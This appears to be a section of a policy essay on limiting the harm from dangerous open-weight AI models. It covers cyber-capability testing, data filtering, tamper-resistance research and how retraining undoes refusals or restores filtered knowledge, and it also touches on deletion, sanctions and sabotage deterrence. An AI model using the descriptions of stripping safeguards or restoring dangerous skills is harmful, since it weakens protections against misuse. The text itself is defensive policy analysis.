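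### Testing before publication

A developer can decide not to publish a dangerous model if someone tests it first. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the company released the weights, and published their results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, TechInformed reports. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so Kimi K3 was further behind the American models in ability than the difference in steps implies. Even so, the testers judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone told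 it to and gave it initial access.

Moonshot then published the weights, and neither government had the power to stop a Chinese company from doing so. The test gave defenders some warning but could not keep the model from spreading. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

*Beyond the Binary* proposes basing release rules on test results. Developers could still publish most models openly. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, under an application process like the one for medical records in UK Biobank. Other users could work with the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

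Approved researchers are the weak point when access to a model is restricted to them. Meta's LLaMA leaked under such a restriction. Licences don't do much to prevent misuse either. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open models even though the licence prohibited it.

### The American dispute over open weights

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models started a public argument. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 companies among the letter's signatories. Google and OpenAI signed, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier AI laboratory to decline.

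Most of the signatories' economic arguments are good. Small companies and universities can build on an open model without paying for a training run, choose a cheap model for simple work, and keep their data on their own machines. They don't have to worry that a supplier will raise its prices or withdraw the model. Outside researchers can also study the weights directly and may find faults that the developer missed.

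On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', as Hugging Face had just discovered. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events after the July break-in. They first tried leading closed models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

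The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and none of the passwords and keys in the log left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on closed models.

This is strong evidence for letting people keep the open models they already have, which most proposed halts would allow. It is weaker evidence for publishing more powerful ones, since GLM-5.2 was already capable enough for this work. Closed developers could also approve investigators in advance and relax the filters for them, but they would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

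Anthropic replied to the letter three days later. It said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. It wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. It doubts the signatories' claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It also thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, and so include China.

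Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia, one of the signatories, sells the chips people use to run open ones. But their positions on testing may be close. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If a bad result in a pre-release test counts as demonstrating harm, their position is close to Anthropic's. If someone has to suffer the harm first, the protections will come too late, because by then nobody can recall the model.

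The White House presented its voluntary testing framework to leading companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and it defines neither term clearly. The government can review such a model before release, for up to 30 days. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment and the company's employees have limited access to it. The framework excludes open models and says nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

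Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Some people who work with open models are unhappy too, because customers may prefer closed models that the government has approved.

Excluding open models from the test is a mistake for anyone trying to preserve the option of a halt. The test matters more for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't withdraw open models later.

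China may restrict some AI hacking capabilities before the United States does. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The draft was still open for comment on 24 October, and it is unclear whether publishing weights would count as an export. If it did, the rules could limit the hacking skills of the world's best open models. The bipartisan US FRONTIER Act would put frontier AI under civilian oversight, but it had not become law by early December.

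### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer that wants to publish a model can try to keep it from learning dangerous skills. Anyone who has the weights can easily undo trained refusals, but they would have to teach the model from scratch any skills it never learned.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking as post-training increased, and traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks, saying it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights.

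The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each had to attack recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model received the source code and a short hint, and it succeeded if it could run code of its choice on the target within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

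| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal cut K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 from 57.2 points to 47.7, or by about a sixth. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison, which few developers do. But the released model is still far better at hacking than K3, and a hacker who wants the lost capability can use DeepSeek's open model, so one careful developer can't achieve much alone.

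Hacking is probably one of the hardest skills to filter out of training data, because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, and the same is likely to be true of AI research. Dangerous biology is easier to separate from the other knowledge a model needs. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models pretrained on data filtered to remove texts on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The models did badly on proxy tests for knowledge of biological threats, but their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens.

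That is a lot of resistance for a safeguard on an open model, but not much compared with a state's resources. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. For a trillion-parameter model that used all its weights, 300 million tokens would take 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could do in about 75 minutes at 40% utilisation. The protection might hold for much longer, but the experiment does not show this. Someone with the weights could also give the model the missing texts in its prompt.

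Later work supports the basic finding. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two 2026 studies in which filtering took orders of magnitude more computing to undo. It is less clear whether filtering works as well for models trained on proteins and genomes. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers then trained it on those genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities.

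The same paper describes a second method, in which the developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights during training and removes those weights before release. One training run then produces a full model for trusted users and a safer one for everyone else. Anthropic has worked on similar methods with AE Studio, another research group. The drawback is that the full model still exists, and a thief would choose to steal that one.

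Filtering pretraining data is also hard to combine with a halt, because it requires pretraining a new model, the activity a halt is most likely to forbid. Developers would have to adopt filtering before the halt, or governments would have to make an exception for such training. In either case, filtering would not affect copies of older, unfiltered models.

### Models that resist change or need particular chips

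Researchers have also tried to build models that stop working properly, or at least don't learn, when someone tries to retrain them. One method, TAR, adds safeguards during training that are meant to survive tampering. Another, Deep-Lock, encrypts the weights so that only someone with the key can modify the model. A third, unlearning, tries to erase particular knowledge after training. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* called all three promising but early-stage.

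Such a model would greatly weaken the argument against a halt. A holder could still use the copy as it was, but could not turn it into something more dangerous. It has been hard to tell which methods work. *TamperBench* (2026) explains that earlier studies used different attacks and different measures of success, so nobody could compare their results. Its developers built a common test and tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models and variants, some with added defences. A common test should make exaggerated claims easier to spot, but it can't cover attacks invented after the weights are out.

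A developer could instead design a model to run only on particular chips. This would help most against theft, since a thief would need the right hardware as well as the weights. It would help little with published models, whose developers want people to run them on whatever hardware they have. A state might still get around the restriction by stealing or copying the hardware, or by bribing someone who holds the key.

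Barnett and colleagues gave both ideas their lowest readiness rating in 2025, meaning that not even a working prototype existed for either. Research has continued, but plans for a halt should not rely on either idea yet.

### Deleting the strongest models

Developers who can't protect their best models could delete them. The September 2026 proposal based on breakout time suggests deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Nobody could then steal or distil these models, and a company that broke the halt would have to start from a weaker model.

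But deletion can't set anyone back further than the best published model, because anyone can download that one again. The proposal estimates that open models are six to eight months behind the leaders. If the leaders are 18 months from AI that fully automates its own improvement, which is the midpoint of the proposal's estimate, falling back to the best open model would put them 24 to 26 months away, barely enough to meet the proposal's target. With Raschka's estimate of a lag of about three months, they would be only about 21 months away.

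Every new open release reduces what deletion can achieve. Governments would therefore have to limit open releases before requiring deletion. Otherwise, companies would destroy their best models only for someone else to publish an equivalent a few months later. Researchers would also remember how they had built the deleted models, and could probably rebuild them faster than the first time if they had the chips.

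Deleting a model would do more harm than good if someone had already stolen a copy undetected. If the thief were a foreign intelligence service, it would be left with the best model in the world, and nobody else could study that model or use it for defence. A developer also could not prove to a suspicious rival that it had deleted every copy, as Barnett argues.

Governments could reduce this danger by keeping a single encrypted copy offline and splitting the key between several countries, so that no country could use the model alone. This would preserve the model for an emergency but leave one copy that could be stolen. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it deactivated and encrypted its unreleased model after the Hugging Face break-in.

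### Using the lag to prepare

After a model has spread, governments and companies can still make it less useful to attackers. AISI describes the delay between closed and open models as advance notice. Once a closed model can break into a certain kind of network, defenders can expect an open model to do the same some months later.

Software companies can use the closed model during those months to find and fix flaws in their products, but the people who run the software then have to install the fixes. If open models catch up in five months, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in AISI's tests, and a hospital takes eight months to install an update, attackers have three months to use the flaw. Moonshot's own test used recently disclosed flaws, which defenders may already know about but haven't yet fixed everywhere.

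Other defences work no matter which model the attacker has. The intruders at Hugging Face moved between several internal systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. Barnett and colleagues suggest fail-safes for power grids, stock markets and supply chains, so that a failure in one part does not bring down the rest.

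While a halt keeps leading developers at their current models, defenders know the strongest model that outsiders can catch up with and can keep preparing for it. But if an outsider overtakes the halted developers, defenders will no longer be able to use a closed model to anticipate what is coming. Governments would then depend on intelligence about the outsider's work, or would learn of its capabilities from the first attack.

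A few months is much too short to prepare defences against a biological attack. Anthropic worries that sufficiently capable models could help people weaponise a pandemic virus quickly with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. It cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Governments would need to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve vaccine production before any model, open or closed, reached that level.

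Better defences make it harder for anyone who has the weights to do serious harm. They are the main protection against small groups, which a halt and chip controls barely affect. Defences do little to stop a state from using a stolen model to build a better one.

### Sanctions

Governments can punish a holder even though they can't take the weights back. They can stop it buying chips, renting computing power abroad or selling its products. This could matter to a company such as Moonshot, which needs foreign customers and scarce chips. A criminal group has less to lose, and a government that stole weights in secret won't face sanctions until somebody finds out.

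The penalty also has to fall on the right people. A ban on American companies using Chinese open models would make the developers lose some customers, but as Anthropic points out, it would not reduce misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic would rather tighten controls on chips and act against large-scale distillation, which would make it harder to train dangerous models.

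Threats also have limits. The Decoder reports that in July the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of having access to banned Nvidia chips. Three months later, Moonshot released a much better model. This doesn't show that sanctions would fail, because an accusation is weaker than a penalty. But sanctions imposed after a leak would have to work quickly, and cutting off new chips would take longest to affect a state that already had plenty.

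### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, relies on a stronger threat. If a state tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking its data centres, and this prospect would deter states from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They combine it with export controls and better security to keep AI away from rogue actors.

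The plan's main attraction is that it doesn't require rivals to trust one another or agree on inspections. A government that refused to join a halt might still hold back if it expected to lose its data centres. The threat could therefore delay a more dangerous model even when that government was known to have stolen the weights.

Sabotage works best against a large project that rivals can see. A holder of copied weights can rely more on post-training and less on giant training runs, so its work may fit into smaller sites. Spies and satellites might miss a site with 1,000 H100s. If a rival found and destroyed it, the holder would lose equipment and time, but could load another copy of the weights from a portable drive and carry on wherever it had more chips. A developer with only one well-guarded copy might lose the model itself.

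States would also have to decide when to attack. No test reliably shows that a project is about to produce a dangerous model, and during a fast takeoff the first clear signs might appear only a few months before the model does. A state could therefore act early and attack a harmless project, or wait for proof and act too late. A nuclear-armed victim might retaliate in either case, perhaps against the attacker's data centres.

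The threat of sabotage could make a treaty harder to enforce. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to spread its chips over many sites, put them underground and keep their locations secret. Inspectors would then have to find those chips, and the state would be reluctant to declare its data centres because an attacker could use the list to choose targets.
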